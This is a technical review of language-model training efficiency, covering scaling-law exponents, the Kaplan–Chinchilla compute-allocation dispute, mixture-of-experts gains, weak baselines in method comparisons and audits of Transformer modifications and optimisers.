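Gundlach and colleagues tested how much the slope matters by changing the gap between the LSTM and Transformer exponents by 25% in either direction. When they kept the losses at 10^16 FLOPs at their measured values, the total gain ranged from 485× to 35,860×. Without that constraint, it ranged from 17× to 2.16 million×. The switch to Transformers and the rebalancing together still supplied most of the gain in each case, so the share from scale-dependent changes is less sensitive to this gap than the total is.

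The statistical uncertainty in the LSTM exponent is ±0.001, but that excludes the effect of tuning. LSTMs traditionally used dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training to prevent overfitting. Removing it lowered the loss of one small LSTM from 6.5 to 5.9. On the fitted curve, that drop is equivalent to using about 8 times the compute, which is more than the modern Transformer's whole advantage at a loss of 5.3. Gundlach and colleagues did remove dropout, and they tuned the learning rate separately for each architecture, but they acknowledge that a better search might still change the exponent, since few people have studied how to scale LSTMs.

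Another concern is that the Transformers gained layers as they became wider, reaching 16 at the largest size, while the LSTM always had one. About 19 million of the largest LSTM's 20.5 million parameters are in the table that converts tokens into numbers, which leaves only a little over a million for processing text. A two-layer LSTM did worse at every size and had an even shallower slope, so the lack of depth alone does not explain the LSTM's weaker scaling. The comparison is still better evidence about one old LSTM recipe than about recurrent networks in general.

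A new method's benefit can also shrink as scale increases. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped pretrain GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Mohri and colleagues projected the same for data filtering. Developers tend to keep the methods that still work at large scale, which may be why scale-dependent gains stand out among the gains from methods everybody uses.

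### Mixture-of-experts

Mixture-of-experts models allow a test of this view at larger scale. They replace some blocks of the network with many smaller "experts", and a router sends each token to only a few of them. Gundlach and colleagues assumed that this design gives at most a constant 2× gain in training efficiency, but the evidence is mixed on whether the gain is constant across scales.

*Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models* (2022) found that adding experts helps less as the model gets larger, although the benefit would last beyond 900 billion parameters. In *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts* (2024), Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues allowed the size of the experts to vary and found instead that the advantage over dense models grows with model size and training budget. The usual practice of making each expert as large as the block it replaces was almost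 never the best choice, so the studies may disagree partly because one tested a better version of the method. Forethought puts Krajewski and colleagues' estimated gain at 20× for 10^20 FLOPs.

The most detailed evidence comes from Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Greater Leverage*. They trained more than 300 models and first worked out how the best learning rate, batch size and split between model size and data change with compute. Mixture-of-experts models train best with larger batches than dense models do, so using the same settings for both would favour one of them. They found that the gain rises with compute and as the router uses a smaller fraction of the experts. For a design that activates 3.1% of its experts, their fitted formula implies gains of about 2.9× at 10^18 FLOPs, 4.5× at 10^20 and 7.2× at 10^22.

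They then checked the last figure with a larger run. A mixture-of-experts model with 17.5 billion parameters, of which 0.85 billion are active for any one token, slightly outperformed a 6.1-billion-parameter dense model. Both trained on the same trillion tokens, but the mixture-of-experts model used about a seventh of the compute. This single comparison confirms the size of the gain near 10^22 FLOPs, but the evidence that the gain grows with scale comes from the smaller runs, at up to 3 × 10^20 FLOPs. The mixture-of-experts model also has to keep almost three times as many parameters in memory, which FLOPs don't measure.

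Theory gives more support to a gain that stays constant with scale. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) derives the same scaling exponents as for dense networks when it counts only active parameters. Choosing k experts from M adds a penalty proportional to k·log(eM/k), which changes the constants. A gain could still grow over the range of scales tested in experiments and level off at larger scales.

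If the gain reaches 7× at 10^22 FLOPs, using it in place of the 2× in the breakdown would raise the total from 3,360× to about 12,000× and leave very little of it scale-invariant. However, the 7× gain would not describe 2023, because it comes from designs with many small experts, which mostly came into use later.

### Whether recipes change the exponent

The LSTM's poor scaling may not extend to all recurrent networks. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) compared Llama-style dense Transformers with the xLSTM, a redesigned recurrent network that can process a whole passage in parallel during training and has ordinary feed-forward layers between its recurrent ones. The comparison covered 672 training runs, with 80 million to 7 billion parameters and up to 8.5 × 10^22 FLOPs. The xLSTM had a lower loss at every compute budget tested.

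Part of the xLSTM's advantage comes from the length of the text, which was 8,192 tokens in the main comparison. The compute needed for attention, the step in which a Transformer compares tokens with one another, grows with the square of that length, while the compute for the recurrent step grows only in proportion to it. The xLSTM can use the compute it saves for a larger network. Gundlach and colleagues used passages of only 128 tokens, where this difference hardly matters. The xLSTM also benefits from decades of later work, so its success doesn't show that the old LSTM is competitive. But it suggests that the 352× gain comes from a whole package of design and training choices rather than from replacing recurrence with attention.

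Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, go further and argue that changes to data and architecture leave the exponents of current language models alone. In their account, loss has three sources above the floor. Error from incomplete training falls as the cube root of training time because of softmax, the function that turns a network's outputs into probabilities. Error from fitting many concepts into too few dimensions falls in proportion to the network's width, and error from its limited number of layers falls in proportion to depth. With the best shape and the best split of compute, these combine into

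L = c/C^(1/6) + L₀

Here L₀ is the floor, and data and architecture affect only c and L₀. A recipe that lowers c would then give the same gain at every budget. All recipe gains among ordinary Transformers would therefore be scale-invariant, except those that come from correcting how developers use their compute.

The near-identical slopes of the retro and modern Transformers fit this theory, as do the losses of the three Transformer families that Liu and Gore examined. The theory does not easily explain the growing gain from mixture-of-experts, or the experiments by Ardalani and colleagues in which cleaning the data changed the exponents. However, the curves in those experiments may cover too narrow a range to distinguish a change in exponent from a change in coefficient.

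The theory also casts doubt on the LSTM extrapolation. It predicts an exponent of about 0.167 for large, well-trained models, which is close to Hoffmann's 0.154 but far from the 0.093 that Gundlach and colleagues measured. If very small Transformers have not yet reached their long-run slope, small LSTMs may not have either. And if something like the depth term applies to recurrent networks, a single-layer LSTM would eventually stop improving however wide it became, and past some point no amount of compute would let it match a Transformer. The gap at modern budgets could therefore be larger or smaller than 352×.

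### Why scale has no single share

Scale dependence makes compute's share of the credit depend on the order of counting, even when every curve is known exactly. The fitted lines for the LSTM and the modern Transformer give these reducible losses:

| | 10^16 FLOPs | 10^22 FLOPs |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 3.36 | 1.33 |
| Modern Transformer | 2.80 | 0.78 |

Progress runs from the top left to the bottom right. Measured in logarithms, compute accounts for 63% of the fall if it is counted first and 88% if the Transformer is counted first. The Shapley value averages the two orders and gives compute about 75%. In logarithms, compute's contributions under the two orders differ by (γB − γA)·ln(x), where x is the millionfold increase in compute. This difference comes from the combination of the two changes. It is zero if the exponents are equal and otherwise grows as compute increases.

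The share credited to compute also depends on the unit. Measured in plain loss instead of logarithms, it is 78% in either order, because the Transformer happens to lower the loss by nearly the same amount at these two budgets. A percentage for scale therefore has to be stated with both an order and a unit. Neither is needed to estimate the result of a specific alternative. On these curves, a developer who kept the LSTM but had 10^22 FLOPs would have reached a loss of 1.33, and one who had the Transformer but only 10^16 FLOPs would have reached 2.80.

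## How training settings distorted the compute-optimal scaling laws

Gundlach and colleagues attribute about a sixth of the efficiency gains they measured to a correction in how developers divide compute between parameters and tokens. Developers needed the correction because Kaplan and colleagues had given a very different answer to this question from the one Hoffmann and colleagues reached two years later. Later researchers traced most of the difference to details of the experiments, such as how slowly the learning rate rose at the start of training and how much text went into each update. The dispute is an unusually well-documented case of a recipe effect being mistaken for an effect of scale.

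### How to divide a compute budget

The best split follows from the scaling law L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β and the rule C = 6ND. A fixed budget C fixes the product of N and D, so D = C/(6N) and the loss depends on N alone:

L(N) = E + A·N^-α + B·(6N/C)^β

At the lowest point of this curve the derivative is zero, which gives

α·A/N^α = β·B/D^β

In other words, making the model 1% larger would lower the loss by exactly as much as the matching cut in tokens would raise it. Solving for N gives the best model size:

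N* = G·(C/6)^(β/(α + β)), where G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α + β))

So N* grows as C^a, with a = β/(α + β), and the best number of tokens grows as C^(1−a). If α and β are equal, a is 0.5 and the best ratio of tokens to parameters is the same at every budget. If a is above 0.5, this ratio falls as budgets grow.

Kaplan and colleagues estimated a, the exponent relating optimal model size to compute, at 0.73, and Hoffmann and colleagues estimated it at about 0.5. With a thousand times the compute, the optimal model under Kaplan's rule is 155 times as large but trains on only 6.5 times as many tokens, while under Hoffmann's rule both increase about 32 times. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that "Big models may be more important than big data", and developers mostly followed that advice for the next two years.

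Kaplan and colleagues had noticed that, at around 9 × 10^23 FLOPs, their compute law predicted a lower loss than their data law allowed for so few tokens. They thought this might be the point where a model has extracted all the reliable information in text, though they said their estimate could be off by a factor of ten in either direction. Gopher's training budget was close to that point. In hindsight, the two laws more likely conflicted because the rule for dividing compute between model size and data gave large models too little text.

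### Gopher and Chinchilla

Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the exponent a in three ways. In the first, they trained models of each size for four different lengths and found the size with the lowest loss at each amount of compute, which gave 0.50. In the second, they fixed nine compute budgets, trained models of many sizes at each and fitted a parabola to the losses. The bottom of each parabola marks the best size for that budget, and the trend across budgets gave 0.49. In the third, they fitted the five constants of the scaling law to all the runs and used the formula above, which gave 0.46.

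For Gopher's budget, these methods put the best model at between 40 and 70 billion parameters, a quarter of Gopher's size or less. Hoffmann and colleagues tested the prediction by training Chinchilla with about the same compute:

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Tokens per parameter | 1.1 | 20 |
| MMLU (academic exams) | 60.0% | 67.6% |
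| BIG-bench (62 varied tasks) | 54.4% | 65.1% |
| RACE-h (reading comprehension) | 71.6% | 82.3% |

Chinchilla did better than Gopher in 51 of MMLU's 57 subjects. The two models used nearly equal compute, so the improvement must come from the recipe. Besides the split between model size and training data, Chinchilla changed the optimiser, kept a more precise stored copy of its weights, and used a slightly different tokenizer and mix of text and a higher learning rate. When Hoffmann and colleagues trained a 680-million-parameter model with each setup, the changes to the optimiser and the stored weights alone gave clearly better results, so those changes account for some of Chinchilla's lead.

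A smaller experiment better isolates the effect of the split. With 10^21 FLOPs, Hoffmann and colleagues trained one model of the size Kaplan's rule recommends, about 4.7 billion parameters, and one of the size their own rule recommends, about 2.8 billion. They kept batch size, learning rate and the ratio of depth to width the same, and the smaller model performed better. This supports the direction of the correction, but it doesn't show how much of the 7.6-point gain on MMLU came from the split.

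### Why the two laws disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues attributed their disagreement with Kaplan and colleagues mainly to the learning-rate schedule. Developers usually lower the learning rate over a run, which reduces the final loss. Kaplan and colleagues used one long schedule for every model and took losses from partway through it, before the learning rate had finished falling. Those losses were higher than they would have been if the schedule had been set to end at that point, so the method overstated the loss of short runs. Hoffmann and colleagues showed that a mismatched schedule raises the loss, but not that it changes the best split of compute between model size and training data.

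Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, tested this with more than 900 training runs. They first reproduced Kaplan's result in a modern setup, then corrected one suspected fault after another and measured a each time. Their models had 5 to 901 million parameters, and their budgets ran from about 10^16 to 2.6 × 10^19 FLOPs. They repeated the whole sequence on two web text collections:

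| Setup | a on RefinedWeb | a on OpenWebText2 | Best tokens per parameter, RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan's settings | 0.835 | 0.864 | 8 to 1,536 |
| Count the last layer's compute | 0.706 | 0.699 | 9 to 232 |
| Also shorten the warmup | 0.602 | 0.603 | 7 to 50 |
| Also match the decay to each run | 0.571 | 0.574 | 10 to 39 |
| Tune the optimiser settings, with no decay | 0.497 | 0.518 | 14 to 16 |

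The last column shows how much the best number of tokens per parameter varied across compute budgets. It varied almost 200-fold under Kaplan's settings and was nearly constant after the last change in settings.

A language model's last layer turns its internal signals into a score for each of about 50,000 possible tokens. Kaplan and colleagues left this layer out when counting both parameters and compute. This hardly matters in a large model, but Porian and colleagues' smallest model has 5.2 million parameters with the layer and 0.33 million without it, so its recorded compute is about a sixteenth of the real figure. When models are compared at equal recorded compute, the smallest ones are therefore trained on far more text than they should be. The best model size then comes out too small at low compute budgets and about right at high ones, so it seems to grow faster with compute than it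 does.

Training usually starts with a warmup, during which the learning rate rises from a very low value. Kaplan and colleagues used a warmup of 3,000 updates, or 1.57 billion tokens, for every model. At 20 tokens per parameter, a 5-million-parameter model needs only about 100 million tokens, so its warmup would last 15 times as long as its ideal run. At low compute budgets, the best result therefore came from a very small model trained on enough text to get through the warmup. Once budgets were large enough for that, nearly all the extra compute could go into parameters. Porian and colleagues fixed this by setting the number of warmup tokens equal to the number of parameters.

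Kaplan's schedule lowered the learning rate over 131 billion tokens, but the best runs at these budgets used fewer than 10 billion, so their learning rate fell by less than 1.5%. Porian and colleagues gave every combination of model and budget its own decay schedule, as Hoffmann and colleagues had recommended. This lowered the exponent only from 0.602 to 0.571.

Kaplan's batch size was about 524,000 tokens, so a run of 100 million tokens makes fewer than 200 updates, which is probably too few. Longer runs were less affected, which again favoured small models trained on a lot of text at low compute budgets. Porian and colleagues searched for good batch sizes and learning rates on small models and extended the trend to larger ones. Their smallest model used a batch about a thirteenth as large and a learning rate about four times as high. Because small batches are noisier, they also had to change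 AdamW's β2 setting, which controls how strongly the optimiser smooths its record of past updates.

The final experiment went back to a constant learning rate and still gave an exponent of 0.497, so Hoffmann's law holds without decay. Earlier, adding decay before the other settings were corrected had not produced the law. This rules out decay as the main cause, although decay does lower the loss, and by more at larger budgets. A setting changes the best split of the budget between model size and data only if it helps some splits more than others, and decay seems to have helped them all by similar amounts. Hoffmann and colleagues were partly right to blame the schedule if that includes warmup, but their evidence was about decay, and later researchers understood their claim that way.

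The last step removed the decay, so the effect of tuning should be measured from 0.602. Tuning then lowered the exponent by 0.105, the shorter warmup by 0.104 and counting the last layer by 0.129, so each accounts for roughly a third of the gap. The order of the corrections hardly affects this. With tuned settings but Kaplan's warmup and parameter count, Porian and colleagues measured 0.717, so tuning lowers the exponent by 0.118 if it comes first instead of last. This result is also close to Kaplan's published 0.73, which Kaplan and colleagues got by adjusting the 0.88 in their raw data for the oversized batch.

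Much of the apparent scaling law therefore reflected how Kaplan and colleagues counted parameters, warmed up their models and set the batch size. These effects could not be detected from the quality of the fit. In Porian and colleagues' reproduction on RefinedWeb, a straight line explained 99.9% of the variation in the logarithm of the best model size, slightly more than in the final, corrected experiment. The effects were also hard to see in the curve of loss against compute, because poor settings raised the loss of small models while the missing layer understated their compute, and the two errors almost cancelled. Kaplan's settings thus distorted the advice on how to allocate compute much more than the estimate of how much compute helps.

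All these errors shrink as models grow. The shorter warmup and the tuning each lowered the loss by up to 0.5 at the smallest budgets, but by very little at the largest. This is a problem for scaling research, which uses small runs to predict large ones. Porian and colleagues tuned each model at 20 tokens per parameter, which might have biased the result towards a ratio close to 20. They think the effect is small, since the original settings already suited longer runs. The corrected trend also predicts a best model within 15% of Chinchilla's size at Chinchilla's compute budget, which is more than 20,000 times the largest they used.

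### How much the parameter count explains

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, approached the problem from the other side. They took Hoffmann's law as true and worked out what Kaplan and colleagues would have measured if it were. Kaplan's count excludes the embeddings, the table that converts tokens into numbers. The size of this table grows with the network's width, while the rest of the network grows roughly with the cube of the width. If N is the count without embeddings, the total in Hoffmann's models is about

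N + 47,491·N^(1/3)

The two parts are equal when N is about 10 million. Well above that size, the choice of count makes little difference. Below it, a trend that is a straight line when plotted against one count is curved when plotted against the other.

Pearce and Song then simulated training curves for 20 models ranging from 790 parameters to 1.58 billion, the range Kaplan and colleagues had covered, and fitted a straight line to the best ones. The exponent was between 0.74 and 0.78, depending on the version of Hoffmann's constants. They also trained five tiny models, which gave an exponent of 0.49 with all parameters counted and 0.74 without the embeddings. Giving every model several training lengths, each with its own learning-rate decay, raised the exponent from 0.46 to 0.49, whereas Hoffmann's explanation predicts a fall.

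Pearce and Song attribute much of the gap to counting, whereas in Porian and colleagues' sequence it explains a little over a third. The estimates differ partly because Pearce and Song were explaining the adjusted 0.73, while Porian and colleagues were explaining the raw 0.88. Pearce and Song's simulation also includes far smaller models, where the counting error is largest. Porian and colleagues add that Pearce and Song did not identify the long warmup as a cause. The exact share due to counting is therefore uncertain, but both studies find that counting matters a lot and decay matters little.

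### Errors in Hoffmann's own fit

Hoffmann's third method gave an exponent of 0.46, while the other two gave about 0.5. At Chinchilla's budget, the third method's constants imply about 70 tokens per parameter instead of 20. To investigate, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered about 240 of the original data points from the positions and colours of dots in a published chart. The published formula did not fit these points.

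Besiroglu and colleagues found two errors that distorted Hoffmann and colleagues' fit. First, Hoffmann and colleagues rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the token penalty by about 13% for a typical dataset. Second, their curve-fitting program stopped too early because they averaged the errors over the data points instead of summing them, which made the values small enough to trigger the stopping rule. This second error also explains the implausibly narrow range of 0.454 to 0.455 for the exponent. A range that narrow would require about 600,000 training runs, and Hoffmann and colleagues probably had fewer than 500. One of their paper's lead authors confirmed the early stopping. Besiroglu and colleagues' own fit gives an exponent of 0.51, with a standard error of 0.02, and about 20 tokens per parameter, in line with the other two methods.

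The new constants (E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366) also reduce the estimated benefit of the better split. They imply that a model with the best split would need about half of Gopher's compute to match Gopher's predicted loss, rather than the roughly one quarter implied by the published, rounded constants. Gundlach and colleagues used the original constants to estimate the benefit of correcting the split, so their estimate may also be too high.

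Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, examined another possible weakness, the parameter counts that Hoffmann and colleagues listed. These counts don't match the network dimensions listed beside them, and differ from a standard calculation by up to 15.2%. Schaeffer and colleagues refitted the law with three versions of the counts, and the best ratio was about 20 tokens per parameter each time.

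They then deliberately distorted the parameter counts. Multiplying every count by the same factor changed the recommended ratio of tokens to parameters but left it constant across compute budgets. Adding the same number to every count made the ratio rise or fall with compute, because a fixed amount is a larger share of a small model. Kaplan's missing layer had a similar effect. The results support the advice to scale parameters and tokens together, but they come from the same training runs as the original law, so they can't show that 20 tokens per parameter is the right ratio for other data or recipes.

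Hoffmann's second method, which fits a parabola, also introduces errors, and Czech and colleagues point out that Meta, DeepSeek and other leading developers have used it. At a fixed budget, the curve of loss against the logarithm of model size matches a parabola only very close to its lowest point. Unless α equals β, the curve rises more steeply on one side, so the fitted minimum is slightly off the real one. This shifts the recommended size by the same factor at every budget, which makes the size wrong but leaves the exponent correct. The error is worse when the tested sizes are not centred on the best one and the mismatch changes with the budget, because the exponent is then wrong too.

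Czech and colleagues recovered Meta's test results for Llama 3 from a published chart and analysed them with both the parabola method and a direct fit of the scaling law. The parabola method recommended about 60% more tokens. If the direct fit is correct, following that recommendation at the budget of Llama 3 405B would waste 6.5% of the compute, or about $1.4 million (90% interval $0.4 million to $2.9 million). Most of the waste seems to come from Meta's choice of model sizes, since a simulation of a narrow, drifting set of sizes on a similar loss curve wasted only 0.2% of the compute. The two methods almost agreed after Czech and colleagues removed the budgets with badly centred or nearly flat curves.

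The loss curve is nearly flat around its minimum, so developers can get the token count wrong by 60% with little increase in loss. The flatness also makes the minimum hard for researchers to locate, because modest differences in how well they tuned each model can move the apparent minimum a long way.

### A ratio that still depends on the recipe

Recent work suggests that tuning still affects these laws. *Skaling* (2026) warns that different rules for setting the learning rate and batch size can shift the inferred best ratio, and that this partly explains why datasets from different studies disagree. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) adds batch size to the scaling law as a separate variable and finds that the result can differ considerably from Hoffmann's. Fitting such a law still requires finding the best learning rate for every combination of model size, tokens and batch size, and one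 dataset used for this has roughly 3,000 runs.

Researchers also still disagree about what causes these differences. DeepSeek measured an exponent of 0.578 on OpenWebText2 and attributed it to the high quality of the text. Porian and colleagues measured 0.518 on the same dataset and suspect that DeepSeek's larger runs repeated some of the data. The MiniCPM team, which develops a family of small models, found that the best ratio of tokens to parameters was much higher than Hoffmann's and attributed this to improvements in model design. Porian and colleagues used most of the design advances in Llama 2, which the MiniCPM team had cited as another example, and still got results close to Hoffmann's. Nobody has run the experiments that would settle either question.

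### Training past the optimum

The compute-optimal split leaves out the compute needed to run the model after training. Training takes about 6ND operations and inference takes about 2N per token, so a model that processes T tokens after training uses about 6ND + 2NT operations in total. A developer who expects heavy use can reduce total compute by training a smaller model on more tokens.

With Besiroglu and colleagues' constants, a model with half Chinchilla's parameters would need about 3.6 trillion training tokens, or roughly 100 per parameter, to match Chinchilla's predicted loss. Training it would take 30% more compute, but running it would take half as much per token. After about 2.5 trillion tokens of use, the smaller model would have used less compute in total. It would also need half the memory, which matters to anyone with modest hardware.

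*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes models trained on far more than 20 tokens per parameter as deliberately overtrained for this reason. Czech and colleagues find this practice typical for small and medium-sized production models, while developers still often train their largest models close to the optimum. Nvidia trained the model behind Minitron on more than 500 tokens per parameter.

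Overtraining makes it easy to misjudge why a small model performs well. In the example above, the half-size model matches Chinchilla with the same data quality, architecture and optimiser. Someone who compared only parameter counts would conclude that methods had become twice as efficient, although the smaller model took more compute to train. Part of the apparent progress in small models since 2022 comes from longer training.

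Comparing models by training compute avoids that mistake but introduces the opposite one. An overtrained model has a higher loss than a compute-optimal model trained with the same compute, so its recipe looks worse than it is. If Besiroglu and colleagues' constants applied to the Nvidia model, a compute-optimal model could match its loss with about 2.6 times less compute. A regression that includes only total compute would treat that difference as a weakness in Nvidia's methods, even though Nvidia chose to use the extra compute to get a smaller model.

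## Whether recipe improvements survive equal tuning and replication

To measure the effect of a recipe change, researchers usually train one model with it and one without, then attribute the difference to the change. But the difference also depends on how well they tuned each model. For example, poor tuning caused about a third of the gap between the Kaplan and Hoffmann exponents. Researchers who propose a new method normally try many settings for it, but may run the old method (the baseline) with settings copied from an earlier paper. The new method can then perform better just because it got more tuning. This is called the weak-baseline problem.

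Slight mistuning matters because loss falls slowly with compute. Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, point out that when the exponent relating loss to compute is 0.05, a 2% change in loss can mean a 40% change in estimated compute. The 40% is a linear approximation, and the exact figure is about 50%. So if poor settings leave the baseline's loss 2% too high, a new method that is no better than a well-tuned baseline will look about 1.5 times as efficient.

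Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rate Matters*, measured how common the problem is in research on LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that freezes a model's weights and trains small add-on matrices. Of 64 papers on improved versions of LoRA, 46 gave results at a single fixed learning rate. Some published gains were very large, including one of 37% on commonsense reasoning. Lee and colleagues retested nine improved versions alongside the original and tuned the learning rate for each. On mathematics problems with a small Qwen model, all ten methods scored within 0.84 percentage points of each other. Across all the tasks and model sizes they tried, the gap was 1–2%.

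Giving every method the same learning rate favours whichever method that rate suits, because the best rate differed as much as tenfold between methods. In classical theory, the best learning rate is inversely proportional to the sharpest curvature of the loss surface, so a method that starts from a more sharply curved point needs smaller steps. Lee and colleagues measured this curvature and found that it was much higher for three of the improved versions, which explains why they needed lower rates.

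### Architecture changes under one recipe

Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021), in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, carried out the first large audit of this kind. They rebuilt more than 40 published changes to the Transformer in a single codebase and trained each one at about 223 million parameters with the same settings. Most gave no meaningful improvement. The ones that helped were mostly small changes (such as the SwiGLU activation function and RMSNorm), changes that added parameters or slowed training, or changes originally developed in that codebase. Coding errors probably don't explain the failures, because the team asked the inventors of 12 methods to check the code, and all six who replied confirmed it was correct.

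The team also tested whether tuning could fix one of the failed changes, the Universal Transformer, which applies the same layer repeatedly. Only two of the 25 configurations they tried beat its original loss of 2.40, and the best reached 2.265, still worse than the ordinary Transformer's 2.182. This is good evidence that tuning doesn't fix the Universal Transformer, but it can't show that tuning would have failed to fix the others.

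SwiGLU and RMSNorm have since become standard, so a new idea now has to beat a stronger baseline. Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, repeated the audit with newer proposals. They tested 19 modifications, though the paper says 20 because it counts the baseline. Each model had 1.2 billion parameters and trained on the same 23 billion tokens with the same optimiser settings, and compute per step differed by at most 0.13%. The main score was average accuracy on 12 tests.

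Zhao and colleagues trained the baseline three times with different random seeds to see how much scores vary by chance. The standard deviation was 0.21 percentage points. They treated a difference from the baseline of more than two standard deviations as a possible effect. Six modifications were better than the baseline by this standard, six were worse and seven were indistinguishable from it.

With 19 comparisons, some of these effects could easily be flukes. If none of the modifications did anything, the chance of at least one false alarm at the usual 5% level would be 1 − 0.95^19, or 62%. Zhao and colleagues therefore applied a Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests and so requires a p-value below 0.0026. Only two improvements passed, Softpick and HybridNorm. They then trained some of the modifications at 3 billion parameters:

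| Modification | What it changes | Points above baseline, 1.2B | Points above baseline, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softpick | Sets below-average attention weights to zero | +0.9 | +1.0 |
| HybridNorm | Normalises before attention but after the feed-forward block | +0.7 | Training failed |
| QK-Norm | Normalises the signals that attention compares | +0.5 | +1.4 |
| QK-Norm with GeGLU | Also changes the activation function | +0.3 | +1.7 |
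| AttnRes | Mixes the outputs of earlier layers in a learned way | −6.1 | −6.7 |
| SSMax | Rescales attention according to text length | −6.2 | Training failed |
| Sigmoid attention | Weights each earlier token independently | −16.1 | −18.0 |

Training with HybridNorm failed at 3 billion parameters with all three seeds, each time soon after the learning rate peaked. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the normalisation after the feed-forward block, which is known to let signals grow too large in deep networks; the larger model had 28 layers instead of 24. They acknowledge that other settings might have kept training stable.

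The count of two survivors is uncertain because the correction assumes that a standard deviation estimated from three runs is exact. HybridNorm had only one run at 1.2 billion parameters, and a t-test that accounts for the uncertainty in the standard deviation gives it a p-value of about 0.11. Softpick had three runs, and Zhao and colleagues' own t-test gives it a p-value of 0.0053, which would be strong evidence if it were the only method tested but does not meet the corrected threshold.

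Results from the larger models, however, indicate that several of the promising modifications probably help a little. All seven that finished training at 3 billion parameters beat the baseline, by 0.9 to 1.7 points. They were all compared with a single baseline run, so an unusually low score on that run could have made all of them look better than they are. But if scores vary as little at this size as at 1.2 billion parameters, the baseline score would have to be more than four standard deviations too low to explain even the smallest lead.

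The ranking of the modifications changed much more between model sizes than the direction of their effects did. QK-Norm with GeGLU rose from seventh to first, while Softpick fell from first to sixth. Size may not be the only reason, because the larger models were trained on the same number of tokens as the smaller ones, which gave them about 8 tokens per parameter, compared with 19 for the smaller models.

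Zhao and colleagues tuned none of the methods individually. They argue that separate tuning would bring back the problem they were trying to remove, and that useful changes should work under an ordinary recipe. But that recipe was developed around the baseline. LayerScale, for example, starts with each layer contributing almost nothing, so it may have needed different settings to catch up. The team also rebuilt only part of HyperConnections, whose inventors reported gains in a far larger mixture-of-experts model. A change that failed here isn't a drop-in improvement at this size, but it may still work with different settings or in a larger model.

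Zhao and colleagues also chose the modifications by hand to cover several parts of the network, so two successes out of 19 is not an estimate of how often published ideas work.

### When loss misses a failure

Sigmoid attention raised the loss by only 2.4%, which on the Kaplan curve is equivalent to needing about 1.6 times the compute. But average accuracy fell from 48% to 32%, roughly chance on these tests. SSMax and AttnRes each lost about 6 points of accuracy, although SSMax raised the loss by 3% and AttnRes by 13%.

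Zhao and colleagues think sigmoid attention can't concentrate on a single earlier word. In standard attention, the weights must sum to one, so a high weight on one token leaves little for the others, but sigmoid attention has no such constraint. With sigmoid attention, accuracy on LAMBADA, where the model must supply the last word of a passage, fell from 42% to nearly zero. Zhao and colleagues report losses of 3 to 8 points on each of the other 11 tests, but the average loss across all 12 tests would then be only 6 to 11 points, not the full 16.

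The 16-point fall may have a simpler cause, a fault in one implementation. This version of sigmoid attention divides each weight by the length of the text. Training and the loss measurement both used passages of 1,024 tokens, while many test questions are much shorter. If the code divided by the question's length, attention in a 100-token question would produce signals about ten times as strong as in training. SSMax also depends on length, but only through its logarithm, and its score fell less. Even if this is the cause, the loss measurement would not have revealed it.

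Pretraining loss is usually a useful guide to task performance. Across the modifications that Narang and colleagues tested, the rank correlation between pretraining perplexity and task performance ranged from 0.69 to 0.87. Perplexity is therefore good enough for screening ideas, but not for approving a change to attention without other tests.

### Optimisers and the GPT-3 learning rate

An optimiser is the rule for updating a model's parameters after each batch of text. AdamW has been the usual choice for years, and researchers have proposed many replacements that they say are 1.4 to 2 times as fast. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025, revised October 2026), Wen, Hall and colleagues tested ten of these replacements against a carefully tuned AdamW.

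Many of the earlier papers took their AdamW settings from GPT-3. Wen and colleagues found that tuning the learning rate alone made AdamW up to twice as fast for a model with about 100 million parameters. A paper could therefore have reported a 2× speedup for a new optimiser that was no better than tuned AdamW.

A baseline can be weak even when its learning rate has been tuned. Sophia is another optimiser whose developers tuned AdamW's learning rate, but their code didn't fully shuffle the training text. This made AdamW's best learning rate much lower than it would be with full shuffling. In Wen and colleagues' setup, Sophia gave no significant speedup for models under 500 million parameters.

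Wen and colleagues tuned each optimiser by changing one setting at a time and keeping any change that lowered the final loss by more than 0.003, until no change did. They did this at several model sizes up to 520 million parameters, then estimated how many tokens AdamW would need to match each result. No optimiser was more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW. The best ones, including Muon and Soap, treat each layer's parameters as a matrix instead of adjusting each parameter separately. They were about 1.3 times as fast as AdamW in models under 520 million parameters, but only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion.

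At 1.2 billion parameters, Muon also scored no better than AdamW on other tests, averaging 66.98% against 67.15%. This is weak evidence against a real gain, because a 1.1× saving corresponds to a loss change of around half a percent, which is too small for a few benchmarks to detect reliably. Muon takes longer per step, however. Wen and colleagues cite work that gets this overhead below 10%, but even that much could cancel most of a 1.1× gain measured in tokens.

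### Why rankings change late in training

Wen and colleagues also found that the ranking of two optimisers can reverse during a run as the learning rate falls. One common explanation compares the loss surface to a river valley. Training makes lasting progress by moving downstream, but large steps make the model bounce between the valley's steep sides, which raises the loss. When the learning rate falls, the bouncing stops and the model settles towards the valley floor.

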